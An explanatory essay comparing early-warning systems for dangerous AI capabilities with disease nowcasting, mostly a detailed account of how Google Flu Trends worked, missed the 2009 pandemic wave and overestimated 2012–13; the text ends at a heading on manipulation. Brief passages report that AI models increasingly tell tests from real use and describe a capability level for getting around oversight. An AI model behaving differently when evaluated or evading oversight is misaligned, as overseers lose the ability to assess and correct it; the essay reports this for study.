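# Early-warning indicators for dangerous AI capabilities and the lessons of failed disease nowcasting

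## What are nowcasts, leading indicators and tripwires?

Early-warning indicators are measurements that people watch to learn of a danger before the full evidence is in. Epidemiologists use them for disease, and AI companies and governments are now building them for artificial intelligence. Both groups do so largely because the evidence they would trust most is slow to arrive.

In the United States, official flu figures come out one to two weeks after patients see a doctor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published its figures for the week ending Saturday 21 November 2026 on Monday 30 November, so a doctor's visit on Sunday 15 November appeared in the public figures fifteen days later. Every number in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) is preliminary, and a child's death from flu may take weeks to reach the agency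 because each case needs an investigation. Flu activity can rise sharply during these delays. The number of states with high or very high levels of flu-like illness nearly doubled, to 30, in the last full week of November, according to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026).

Flu officials know that the next official figure is due on Friday, but for AI the delay before conclusive evidence arrives has no fixed length. Suppose a new model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The proof would be an attack or a foiled attempt, and by then the model might have been on sale for months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly,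 so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed.

### From a doctor's visit to a weekly percentage

The most important flu figure here is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. Each week about 4,000 clinics and practices count their patients with those symptoms and their total patients, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. They report both counts by the following Tuesday afternoon, and CDC normally publishes the result on Friday.

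Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, the documentation of a data service at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example from the first week of 2015, when practices counted 31,483 ILI visits among 771,835 total visits, or 4.08%. Some states have more participating practices than their size would warrant, so CDC weights each state's percentage by population. This raised the national figure to 4.21%.

Those are the counts as they stood in October 2017, long after the last reports had arrived. The first figure released for a week is rougher. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* describes how late reports from practices can change it for several weeks. Flu cases are still reported quickly by the standards of infectious disease. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* compared the US flu system with one for dengue, which relies on laboratory tests. Over 80% of ILI cases were recorded in the week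 the patient came in, while roughly 4% of dengue cases were recorded in the week the illness began. The delay can run to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*.

Even the final percentage measures flu only indirectly. It is based on symptoms rather than laboratory tests, so any virus that causes a fever and a cough adds to it, including COVID-19. Since the 2021–22 season, a visit has counted even when the doctor knows that something other than flu is the cause. Most practices take part voluntarily, and those that do may not represent their state. People who stay at home with flu are not counted. The percentage also rises when fewer patients come in for routine check-ups, even if there are no more cases of flu. CDC cautions that its surveillance can show whether flu is rising or falling but does not directly give the number of illnesses.

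The same percentage can also mean different things in different regions. For the 2025–26 season, CDC set regional baselines, which mark the upper end of the normal range when little flu is circulating. The baseline was 2.0% of visits for Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, and 4.5% for the region that includes New York and New Jersey, so a week at 4% would be twice the baseline in Iowa but below it in New York.

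### Proxies, nowcasts and forecasts

A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. *Social media* (Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a research team that paid for an advertisement that Google showed to Canadians who searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" during the 2004–05 flu season. The daily number of clicks rose and fell with the number of confirmed cases, and the team needed no medical records. In AI, a model's score on multiple-choice biology questions can be a proxy for how much the model could help someone working in a laboratory.

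*Ground truth* is the most trusted available measurement, which people use to check a proxy. Flu estimates built on web searches have been checked against the weekly ILI percentage, despite the flaws just described. The nearest AI counterpart is a record of confirmed harms, but it is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

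A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present level of something whose official measurement arrives late. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* uses the word for an estimate of flu activity made before doctors' reports arrive. A flu nowcast made on Monday might use the weekend's web searches to estimate an ILI percentage that CDC will publish on Friday, when anyone can check the estimate. An AI nowcast might be a developer's estimate, based on flagged conversations and closed accounts, of how heavily criminals are using its models this month. Police reports and security firms' analyses would come later, if at all, and would cover only part of the activity.

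A *forecast* is about the future. On 30 November 2026, CDC forecast between 10,900 and 41,400 new hospital admissions for flu in the week ending 12 December. The upper figure is almost four times the lower, even though the date was less than two weeks away and there are decades of data on flu. AI forecasts tend to look much further ahead with much less data. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for AI capabilities in 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

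### Leading indicators, alert thresholds and tripwires

A *leading indicator* changes before the event of concern, early enough for people to act. In the week of 13 September 2026, for example, doctors and hospitals recorded 140.6 flu visits per 100,000 patients, a rate that the two previous seasons had reached only in early November. Epic Research, the research arm of a medical-records company, published the figure on 8 October in *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026). Flu did then spread early, but CDC pointed out that an early start need not mean a higher peak or a more severe season, and it still rated the season's severity as low at the end of November. The September figure was informative about timing but gave very little information about how bad the winter would be.

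One candidate for a leading indicator in AI is skill at finding flaws in software. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Scores of that kind are a leading indicator of AI-assisted break-ins if they rise before the break-ins do, but not if the break-ins rise first or don't rise at all.

An *alert threshold* is a test result set below the danger level, so that crossing it leaves time to respond. CDC's flu baseline works in much the same way. The agency takes the average ILI percentage in weeks with little flu over the last three seasons and adds two standard deviations (a measure of how widely values scatter around their average). For 2025–26 that gave a national baseline of 3.1%. Epidemics go far above it. The national percentage peaked at 7.7% in the 2009 pandemic, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data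 for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the company's next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level a safety buffer, and it may adjust the thresholds if AI progress speeds up.

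A *tripwire* is a preset result that triggers a preset response. Since 2007, human infection with a novel influenza A virus, typically one from animals, has been a nationally notifiable condition in the United States. A single case calls for a report, even in a quiet flu season, and no official has to judge whether it seems important. In the week ending 21 November 2026, CDC received a report of one such case, an H5 bird flu infection, and confirmed it.

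AI developers' version of the tripwire is the "if-then commitment". Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Roughly, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with such weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six capabilities that might deserve similar preparation.

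A tripwire is a threshold with a response chosen in advance, before anyone has a product launch that depends on the decision. People often use "threshold" and "tripwire" interchangeably, but crossing an alert threshold starts an inquiry, with the response still undecided. By this definition, Google's alert thresholds are not tripwires. When a model crosses one, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. Google's rules allow that plan to include moving the threshold if staff judge that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable.

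### What a model can do and what people do with it

A warning about AI may concern *capability*, meaning what a model can do, or *misuse*, meaning what people are doing with it. Developers look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which test a model's skill in fields such as biology, cyberattack and AI research, usually before release. Evidence of misuse comes from incident reports and from monitoring how customers use a model. Google makes the same distinction, defining its critical capability levels by the minimum capabilities a model would need for severe harm to become possible, and misuse risk as the risk that someone uses such capabilities to cause harm.

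Flu surveillance divides the work in a similar way. CDC's laboratories sequence viruses and test whether antibodies raised against the vaccine strains still recognise them, while the network of clinics counts patients. In November 2026 the laboratories were following a newly named group of H1N1 viruses, subclade E, in case its mutations made the vaccine less effective. Patient counts could not have shown whether this was happening, but hospitals would need those counts, rather than gene sequences, to estimate how many beds to prepare.

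Capability and misuse can also change independently. A model may have a dangerous skill that nobody exploits, perhaps because the developer's safeguards work or because knowledge was never the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues note that it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials limits people who want to make biological and chemical weapons. Misuse can also grow while capability stays the same. Fraudsters do not need the best model on the market, and a service that doubles its customers will probably see more abuse even if the average customer is no more likely to misuse it. Incident counts, whether rising or at zero, are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous a model is.

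Google's framework also covers misalignment, where harm comes from a model's own conduct and requires no ill-intentioned user. Warnings of misalignment rely on capability too. For example, a model reaches one of the framework's levels if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

### How warnings fail

A warning system can miss an event, give a false alarm, or warn too late for anyone to use the warning. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, made the first two errors. Olson and colleagues found that it missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic completely and greatly overestimated the 2012–13 season.

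Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. False alarms are harder to identify. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. It is hard to say whether any of those alarms was false, partly because safeguards that work prevent the harm that would have shown the alarm was right.

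Epidemiologists use two measures to describe misses and false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that raise an alarm, so a system that catches eight epidemics out of ten has a sensitivity of 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-events that raise no alarm, so if the alarm goes off in five of every hundred quiet weeks, specificity is 95%. Lowering an alarm's threshold generally improves sensitivity and worsens specificity. When events are rare enough, most alarms can be false even if specificity is high.

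If flu activity in quiet weeks is normally distributed, about one in forty of those weeks will exceed CDC's baseline by chance. CDC waits for consecutive weeks of elevated activity before it considers a flu season to have begun, which screens out most of these false alarms but delays detection by at least a week.

Neither measure accounts for that lost week, and how much it matters depends on the planned response. In China, web searches for "coronavirus" and "pneumonia" ran eight to ten days ahead of confirmed COVID-19 cases, in a study that Wilson and colleagues review. They ran only five to seven days ahead of suspected cases, so about three days of the apparent head start was probably the time it took to confirm a diagnosis. Ten days is long enough for a hospital to rearrange its shifts but too short for a flu vaccine, which takes around two weeks to produce antibodies, according to Gibbs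 (2026) in *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving*. For some AI models, the warning has to come before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can copy and run them, and the developer cannot recall them.

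## How did Google Flu Trends work, and how wrong was it?

Google Flu Trends was a free website, launched in November 2008, that estimated the US ILI percentage each day from Google searches. CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) reported the company's claim that searches revealed flu activity up to two weeks before the official figures did. The site published US estimates until 2015, and Google replaced the model behind them three times during that period.

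### From 50 million searches to one percentage

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), written by five Google researchers and one from CDC, describes the original method. The team used Google's US search logs from 2003 to 2008 to count how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches in each state each week. They counted every exact wording separately, so "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" were different queries. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state that week, so the result, called a query fraction, does not rise merely because more people are using Google.

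The team tested all 50 million queries, on every subject, against CDC's ILI percentages for nine regions of the country, rather than picking flu-related words by hand. The comparison used 128 weeks per region between September 2003 and March 2007, all within flu seasons, because CDC supplied no regional figures for the rest of the year.

For each query and region, they fitted a line to 96 of the weeks and used it to estimate the other 32. They calculated the correlation between those estimates and the CDC's figures. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series rise and fall together.) They did this four times, leaving out a different quarter of the weeks each time, so every query had 36 correlations across the nine regions. The query's score was the average of those correlations after a standard transformation. Testing every query in every region meant fitting 450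 million models.

The team decided how many queries to keep by adding up the best-scoring ones and checking how well each total matched data from weeks left out of the fitting. The match was best with 45 queries and fell steeply when the team added the 81st, "oscar nominations". Searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu's, also made the top 100. All 45 queries that the team kept had some connection with flu. Eleven concerned flu complications, eight concerned cold and flu remedies, and only four were terms for influenza itself.

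The final model was a single linear regression:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

- P is the ILI percentage, or the probability that a random doctor's visit in the region is for influenza-like illness.
- Q is the share of the region's searches that week that matched any of the 45 queries.
- The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)). If P is 4%, the odds are 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042, and the logit is about −3.18. Log-odds keep every estimate between 0 and 100%, which a straight line through the raw percentages would not.
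- β₀, the intercept, sets the general level of the estimates.
- β₁ sets how strongly the estimate responds to a change in searches.
- ε is the error, the part of the official figure that the searches leave unexplained.

Ginsberg and colleagues fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 points (128 weeks in each of nine regions) and used the same values for every region. At low percentages the odds and the probability are almost equal, so if β₁ were 1, doubling the share of flu searches would roughly double the estimated share of flu visits. The equation has no term for the time of year or the previous week's flu level. With both numbers fixed, the estimates could stay accurate only if the relation between searching and going to the doctor stayed the same.

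### One good season

In the weeks used for fitting, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with CDC's figures. In a stricter test on 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, which the team had not used in any earlier step, the mean correlation was 0.97 and no region fell below 0.92. The team also sent preliminary estimates to CDC each week during the 2007–08 season. On 3 March 2008, these indicated that flu in the Mid-Atlantic states had peaked in the second half of February, which CDC's data later confirmed.

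This was good evidence that the method worked in a season like those it was built on. But the 378 data points (nine regions over 42 weeks) were weaker evidence than 378 independent ones would be, because they cover a single flu season and flu tends to rise and fall across the country at around the same time.

Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert, and they presented the system as a prompt for further investigation rather than a replacement for doctors' reports. They considered that in a pandemic, sick people might keep making the same searches, or worried healthy people might search too and push the estimates up. They did not discuss the possibility that the estimates might be too low.

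The model's target, the ILI percentage, was also an imperfect measure of flu. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou et al., 2011) compared Google's estimates for 2003 to 2008 with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for influenza. Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the laboratory results and 0.94 with the ILI percentages. The ILI percentages themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the laboratory results. Some information about actual infections was lost in using ILI percentages as a proxy for flu, and more was lost in estimating those percentages from searches.

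### The missed wave of spring 2009

In late April 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and visits for flu-like illness jumped across much of the United States in the week ending 2 May. Google's national estimates stayed below the normal baseline from May to August.

Olson and colleagues measured this failure most thoroughly. They compared Google's weekly estimates with medical records over ten flu seasons, from June 2003 to March 2013, for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. The national and regional records came from CDC's network of clinics, and the city records came from the health department's daily data on emergency department visits.

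They measured the size of an epidemic by its *excess*, which is the observed flu-like illness minus the amount they estimated would occur without an epidemic, summed over the weeks of the wave. In spring 2009 the official national excess was 10.3 percentage points. The original Google model gave 0.3, or 3% of the official total. At the peak, CDC's figure was 2.7% of visits and Google's was 1.5%.

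The gap was much wider in New York City, which had its largest epidemic of the decade. Flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits there, while Google's estimate for all of New York State peaked at 1.4%. Olson and colleagues call the missed wave a serious shortcoming because officials most need accurate data at the start of a pandemic.

They also compared how well the model performed in the period used to build it and afterwards, using R-squared (R²), the square of the correlation. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 between March 2007 and August 2009. It fell from 0.79 to 0.27 in the Mid-Atlantic states and from 0.89 to 0.03 in New York. The later period includes the 2007–08 season, when the model did well, so these figures don't measure its performance in the pandemic alone.

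### The rebuilt model and the overshoot

Google launched a new US model on 24 September 2009. According to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), it used the same basic method but added data from the first months of the pandemic and allowed less common queries. It had about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 queries were in both models.

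Google also replaced its published estimates for past years with the new model's. The revised national estimates followed the spring wave closely, with 94% of the official excess. But Google had fitted the new model to that wave, so the match did not show that the model would have detected the wave. Even with this advantage, the model recovered only 28% of the spring excess in New York City.

The autumn wave of 2009 was a fairer test, and the national estimates did reasonably well. They peaked in the same week as the CDC's figures, at 7.1% compared with 7.7%, though their total excess was about a quarter too low. The estimates for New York City rose and peaked three weeks before emergency visits did.

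Cook and colleagues intended to update the model every year, but *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) explained that Google had kept the 2009 version because it seemed to be working. That version stayed in service for almost four years. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates exceeded CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

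In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% when CDC's figure was 1.74%. Copeland and colleagues report this gap of 1.13 percentage points as the largest national error between the 2008 launch and the 2012–13 season. The original model's error was larger at the peak of the spring 2009 wave, when its estimate was at least 1.2 points too low, so their comparison presumably uses the rebuilt model's figures for that spring.

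The errors became much larger the following winter. These are the national percentages that Copeland and colleagues published for five weeks around the peak:

| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Google ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.30 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.85 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.33 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.34 |
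| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.23 |

The CDC's figure peaked in the week of 23 December and fell by almost a quarter the week after. Google's estimate kept rising for three more weeks, so someone relying on it in mid-January would have thought the epidemic was still growing.

Copeland and colleagues say they judged their estimates mainly by how well they identified the start and peak of the season, and generally treated the number of cases as secondary. The model did badly on timing too. By Olson and colleagues' definition of onset, the national estimates put the start of the 2012–13 season in late September, eight weeks early, and the peak three weeks late.

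### Was the estimate 74%, 134% or 168% too high?

All three figures are correct for the 2012–13 season, but they measure different things. In the worst week, beginning 13 January, Google's estimate was 134% above CDC's. Google's peak of 10.6% was 74% above CDC's peak of 6.1%, which fell in a different week. Over the whole season, the excess in Google's estimates was 2.68 times the official excess, or 168% too high. Olson and colleagues also write the ratio as 268%, which is Google's excess as a percentage of CDC's rather than the size of the error.

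Another common figure is 140%. Schneider, van Gool and colleagues (2020), in *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, write that Google overestimated the peak by more than 140%, while *Epidemiological methods in transition* gives 140% as the overestimate for the season. Neither description fits the data above. The number is closest to the error in the worst week and may come from early versions of CDC's figures. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, charted the data available on 26 January. His chart shows a gap of 6.3 points for that week, slightly more than the 6.04 points that Copeland and colleagues later reported. If Google's estimate was the same in both, it was almost 150% higher than the CDC figure available at the time.

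### The last two models

Google's engineers blamed the overshoot on heavy news coverage of flu, an explanation that Lazer and colleagues doubt. Copeland and colleagues proposed reducing the influence of searches that surged with the news and giving each query its own coefficient instead of adding them all together. When they reran the week of 13 January 2013 with separate coefficients, using a technique called ElasticNet, the estimate fell from 10.56% to 5.82%, still well above CDC's 4.52%.

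It is unclear how much of this reached the public site. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), a later post by a Google engineer, describes the 2013–14 model as a retrained version of the original method. The estimates did improve, but Lazer and colleagues found that the 2013–14 peak was still about 30% too high and that the estimates exceeded CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks.

For the 2014–15 season, Google introduced a model that took in CDC's new figures as the season went on, whereas earlier versions had used official data only in training. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* found that accuracy did not improve markedly. In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop running its own site and would supply search data to CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard.

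*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* also argues that the service was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Across the country and its regions, its mean squared error was 5.85 in 2012–13 but between 0.27 and 0.55 in each of the other five seasons studied. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 2.4 percentage points in 2012–13 and 0.5 to 0.7 in the other seasons. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about two and a half times that of the CDC's first figures for each week, which did not yet include late reports.

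This is a fair defence of Google's estimates in ordinary weeks. But the study begins with the 2009–10 season, so it leaves out the missed spring wave, and its comparison with CDC's first figures excludes the worst remaining season. People rely on a warning system most in unusual seasons, and Google Flu Trends did worst in two of those.

### Why a high correlation proved so little

Ginsberg and colleagues used correlation to choose their queries and again to report how well the finished model worked. Olson and colleagues' national results show how little a high value guarantees:

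| Epidemic and model | R² | Google's peak | CDC's peak | Google's excess ÷ CDC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original | 0.91 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, rebuilt | 0.98 | 7.1% | 7.7% | 0.74 |
| 2012–13, rebuilt | 0.90 | 10.6% | 6.1% | 2.68 |

R² was almost the same for the epidemic the model missed and the one it overestimated. This can happen because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every estimate were exactly a tenth of the true figure, or ten times it, the correlation would still be 1.

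The slope of the line relating the two series does show the problem, because a well-scaled model would have a slope of about 1. In New York City in spring 2009, R² was fairly high at 0.78, but the slope was 0.05. When the share of emergency visits for flu-like illness rose by one percentage point, Google's estimate rose by only 0.05 points. Nationally in 2012–13, the slope was 1.91.

Correlation also depends heavily on which weeks are included. For the first wave of 2009, Cook and colleagues report a national correlation of only 0.29 for the original model (an R² of about 0.08), while Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the same model and wave. Cook and colleagues started their count about a month earlier and left out two weeks of intense media attention, including the week when official flu activity peaked. A small rise in Google's estimates around that peak probably accounts for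 much of the higher figure. Similarly, R² for the whole 2012–13 season was 0.90, but in the five weeks around the peak shown earlier, the correlation between Google's figures and CDC's was about −0.76.

An alarm depends on whether an estimate crosses a threshold, so the level of the estimate matters. In spring 2009 Google's national estimates never rose clearly above the baseline, and in 2012 they rose above it eight weeks too early. Cook and colleagues, who relied largely on correlation, nonetheless concluded that both models had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. Olson and colleagues recommend that evaluators also check when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is in total.

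Average error can also mislead, because an error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the figure being estimated. Cook and colleagues calculated a typical error of 0.8 percentage points for the original model in the first wave, not much more than the 0.6 points of earlier years, but the wave peaked at only 2.7% of visits. Lazer and colleagues make the same point about the first week of 2012, when Google's error was about a fifth as large in percentage points as a year later but was still 65% of CDC's figure.

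Later work on search-based estimates has reported proportional error as well as correlation. For example, *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) reports an average error of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.99 for a model that uses only searches. Like the 2007–08 test, however, its test covered a single flu season.

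## Why did its estimates drift away from the truth?

A proxy can fail because its link to what it stands for was partly a coincidence from the start, or because a real link later changed. Only the second is drift in the strict sense, but Google Flu Trends probably had both problems. Researchers have considered four causes: overfitting, changes to Google's search engine, news coverage and deliberate manipulation. No single cause explains both the missed wave of 2009 and the overestimates of 2011 to 2013.

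### A model fitted to four winters

*Overfitting* means fitting a model to chance patterns in one dataset that will not recur in the next. The risk grows with the number of candidates tested, and Google tested 50 million queries against 1,152 data points from only four flu seasons. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of matching the flu figures by luck, about 50 would match, more than the 45 in the finished model.

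Ginsberg and colleagues reduced the risk of chance matches by favouring queries that matched the official figures in all nine regions, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a match in one. All 45 queries in the model were related to flu, but 19 of the 55 queries ranked next were not, and those 19 made up more than half of that group's search volume. Any search that rose and fell with flu scored highly, including searches that were simply popular in winter.

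David Lazer, a Northeastern University political scientist and leading critic of the service, described the original model as "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Google's own breakdown of the queries, reported by Cook and colleagues, supports that description. Flu complications and their symptoms, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, accounted for 48% of the original model's search volume, related diseases such as strep throat for 16%, and antibiotics for 12%. Queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2%.

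People look up bronchitis and strep throat every winter, whether or not there is much flu. In 2009 flu arrived in spring, and people searched for its complications less than the model predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures during the pandemic, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them.

Cook and colleagues argue that the original model was probably not overfitted, because it matched the season Google had held back for testing about as well as the seasons used for fitting. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on coincidences in particular years. But the held-back season was also a winter, so a model that detected winter rather than flu could have matched it too.

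Overfitting may not explain all of the 2009 failure. Cook and colleagues suggest that people with flu may use different search terms in summer. They also cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised CDC's percentage even without more infections. If so, part of the gap came from a change in how CDC's percentage related to infections. Olson and colleagues add that the pandemic affected unusually young patients and varied greatly from place to place. Google could not see a patient's age, and an adult might be searching on behalf of a sick child in another state.

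The later overestimates are much harder to explain by overfitting. In the rebuilt model, 72% of the queries contained the word "flu", and searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume. Some leftover sensitivity to winter might have inflated the estimates in a mild season like 2011–12. But Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a period that included the summers of 2012 and 2013, so most of the summer estimates must also have been too high.

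### When Google changed the search page

*Algorithm dynamics* are changes in how engineers design a service, and in how people use it, that alter the data it produces. Lazer (2014) argues that Google assumed the relationship between flu searches and flu was constant, even as the search technology and people's use of it changed. Google made about 500 improvements to its search engine in a typical year, according to its *The evolution of search in six minutes* (2011).

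The most relevant change came in February 2012. *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012) announced that people who searched for a symptom would often see a list of possible conditions, which they could click to refine their search. Google had already found that people often followed a symptom search with a search for a related condition, and the list made that second search easier. Someone with a cough might therefore make two or three health searches instead of one. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) reported another change that month, a new data source to help generate "related searches".

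Lazer and colleagues think that changes of this kind were at least partly responsible for the overestimates. They also cite a June 2011 change that they believe led people from general flu searches to searches for flu treatments, but the evidence for this is thin. *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008) describes related searches that Google was already offering in June 2008, before Flu Trends launched. The feature that Provine (2011) announced three years later was narrower. It gave people who searched for "greek philosophers" a list of philosophers to click on. The other examples included American authors, films and cruciferous vegetables, and none concerned an illness.

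Google's long run of overestimates began in August 2011, and its estimate was already 65% too high in the first week of January 2012. Google added the list of possible conditions a month later, so the list cannot have started the overestimates, although it could have made them worse the following winter. The June 2011 change came early enough to have started them but had no obvious connection with flu.

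Lazer's team also drew evidence from Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity followed a given series of numbers. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely followed the errors in Google's estimates. Suggested searches could produce that pattern, but news coverage could too, if it made people with an ordinary cold wonder whether they had flu.

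A simplified example shows how a change to the search page can mislead a model. Suppose that 2% of people are ill with flu, and that 20% of the ill and 0.1% of the healthy search for it. The share of all people who search is:

(2% × 20%) + (98% × 0.1%) = 0.4% + 0.098% = 0.498%

A model that has learned those two search rates can work backwards from the share of people searching, S, to the share who are ill:

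estimated share ill = (S − 0.1%) / (20% − 0.1%)

When S is 0.498%, the estimate is 2%, which is correct. Now suppose that suggested searches raise the rate among healthy people from 0.1% to 0.3%. S rises to 0.4% + 0.294% = 0.694%. Nobody else has fallen ill, but the old model now estimates 3.0%, which is 50% too high.

The model would also give 3.0% if healthy people searched as before but the rate among ill people rose from 20% to 30%. The two changes look the same when 2% of people are ill, but not at other levels of flu:

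| People actually ill | Estimate if more healthy people search | Estimate if more ill people search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 6.9% | 9.0% |

Extra searches by healthy people add about one percentage point whatever the level of flu, while extra searches by ill people multiply the estimate by about 1.5. Google's real errors fit neither pattern, since they grew from 1.1 percentage points (65% of CDC's figure) in the first week of 2012 to 6.0 points (134%) in mid-January 2013. A single lasting change before 2012 would not easily explain both errors, so something probably changed between the two winters or during the second one. Candidates include the list of possible conditions and news coverage.

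### Healthy people who read the news

Google's explanation was that heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 led worried people to search for flu. *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013) reports that several outside researchers suspected the same and pointed out that New York State had declared a public health emergency in January.

Google had prepared for short bursts of news coverage, but not for sustained coverage. Copeland and colleagues explain that the system's "spike detectors" compared the latest count for each flu query with the range expected from past variation. If searches rose too sharply, the system treated the increase as artificial and removed it. Google designed the detectors for surges of three to seven days, because it had known since 2008 that most surges caused by news lasted that long. In 2012–13 several queries stayed unusually high for much of the season, and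 the detectors did not correct for this.

The best independent evidence that news distorted online flu data that winter comes from Twitter. In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) tried to separate people who had flu from people who were only talking about it. They used 11,990 hand-labelled tweets to train one classifier to recognise tweets about flu and another to recognise tweets that reported an infection. "I hope I don't get the flu" would pass the first classifier but not the second. They built the system before the season began and ran it throughout.

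The weekly number of infection tweets correlated at 0.93 with CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of tweets containing flu keywords. The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on 3 December 2012, around New Year, when many outlets ran stories about the epidemic, and again in April, when CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China. The infection count rose only slightly or not at all at those times. In the 13 weeks when flu activity changed by more than the average amount, the infection count moved in the right direction 85% of the time and the keyword count 46% of the time.

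This is strong evidence that many people were talking about flu without having it. It doesn't show how many of them also searched Google, or whether those searches were enough to double an estimate. The infection count's advantage also shrank when Broniatowski and colleagues removed the season's general rise and fall from the data. The correlations were then 0.82 and 0.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

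Lazer and colleagues make three objections to the news explanation. One is that a burst of coverage in one winter cannot explain estimates that had been too high for most of the previous year and a half. This objection is convincing, but the count of 100 overestimates in 108 weeks does not show how large each error was, so news could still have caused much of the exceptional error in January 2013.

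They also argue that the rebuilt model had performed well during greater panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This evidence is mostly weak, because the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu were both in the rebuilt model's training data, so Google had chosen queries that tracked the official figures through those panics. Only the autumn of 2009 tested the model on new data. That period supports their objection somewhat, because the estimates were slightly too low while swine flu was still a major news story.

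The remaining objection is that Google's news data appear to begin only in 2010, although Copeland and colleagues' chart of news volume and estimation errors is labelled 2004 to 2013. The chart omits both earlier panics, so it cannot show whether heavy coverage usually led to large errors.

Copeland and colleagues at Google retrained the existing model on data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the five weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season. Retraining cut the sum of the errors for those weeks almost in half, from 22.8 percentage points to 12.0. If that winter's news had been the only cause, data mostly from earlier years should have helped much less. The comparison is rough, because the training data may have included the first weeks of the surge.

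The most plausible explanation is that the relation between searches and flu had been changing since at least the summer of 2011, perhaps partly because of Google's own product changes, and that news coverage then added a large temporary error. Google's remedy was to dampen searches that surged with the news. This would do little about a slow change unrelated to the news, and Lazer and colleagues warned that it could hide real illness in a season with both heavy coverage and a lot of flu.

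### Manipulation and the secret list of searches

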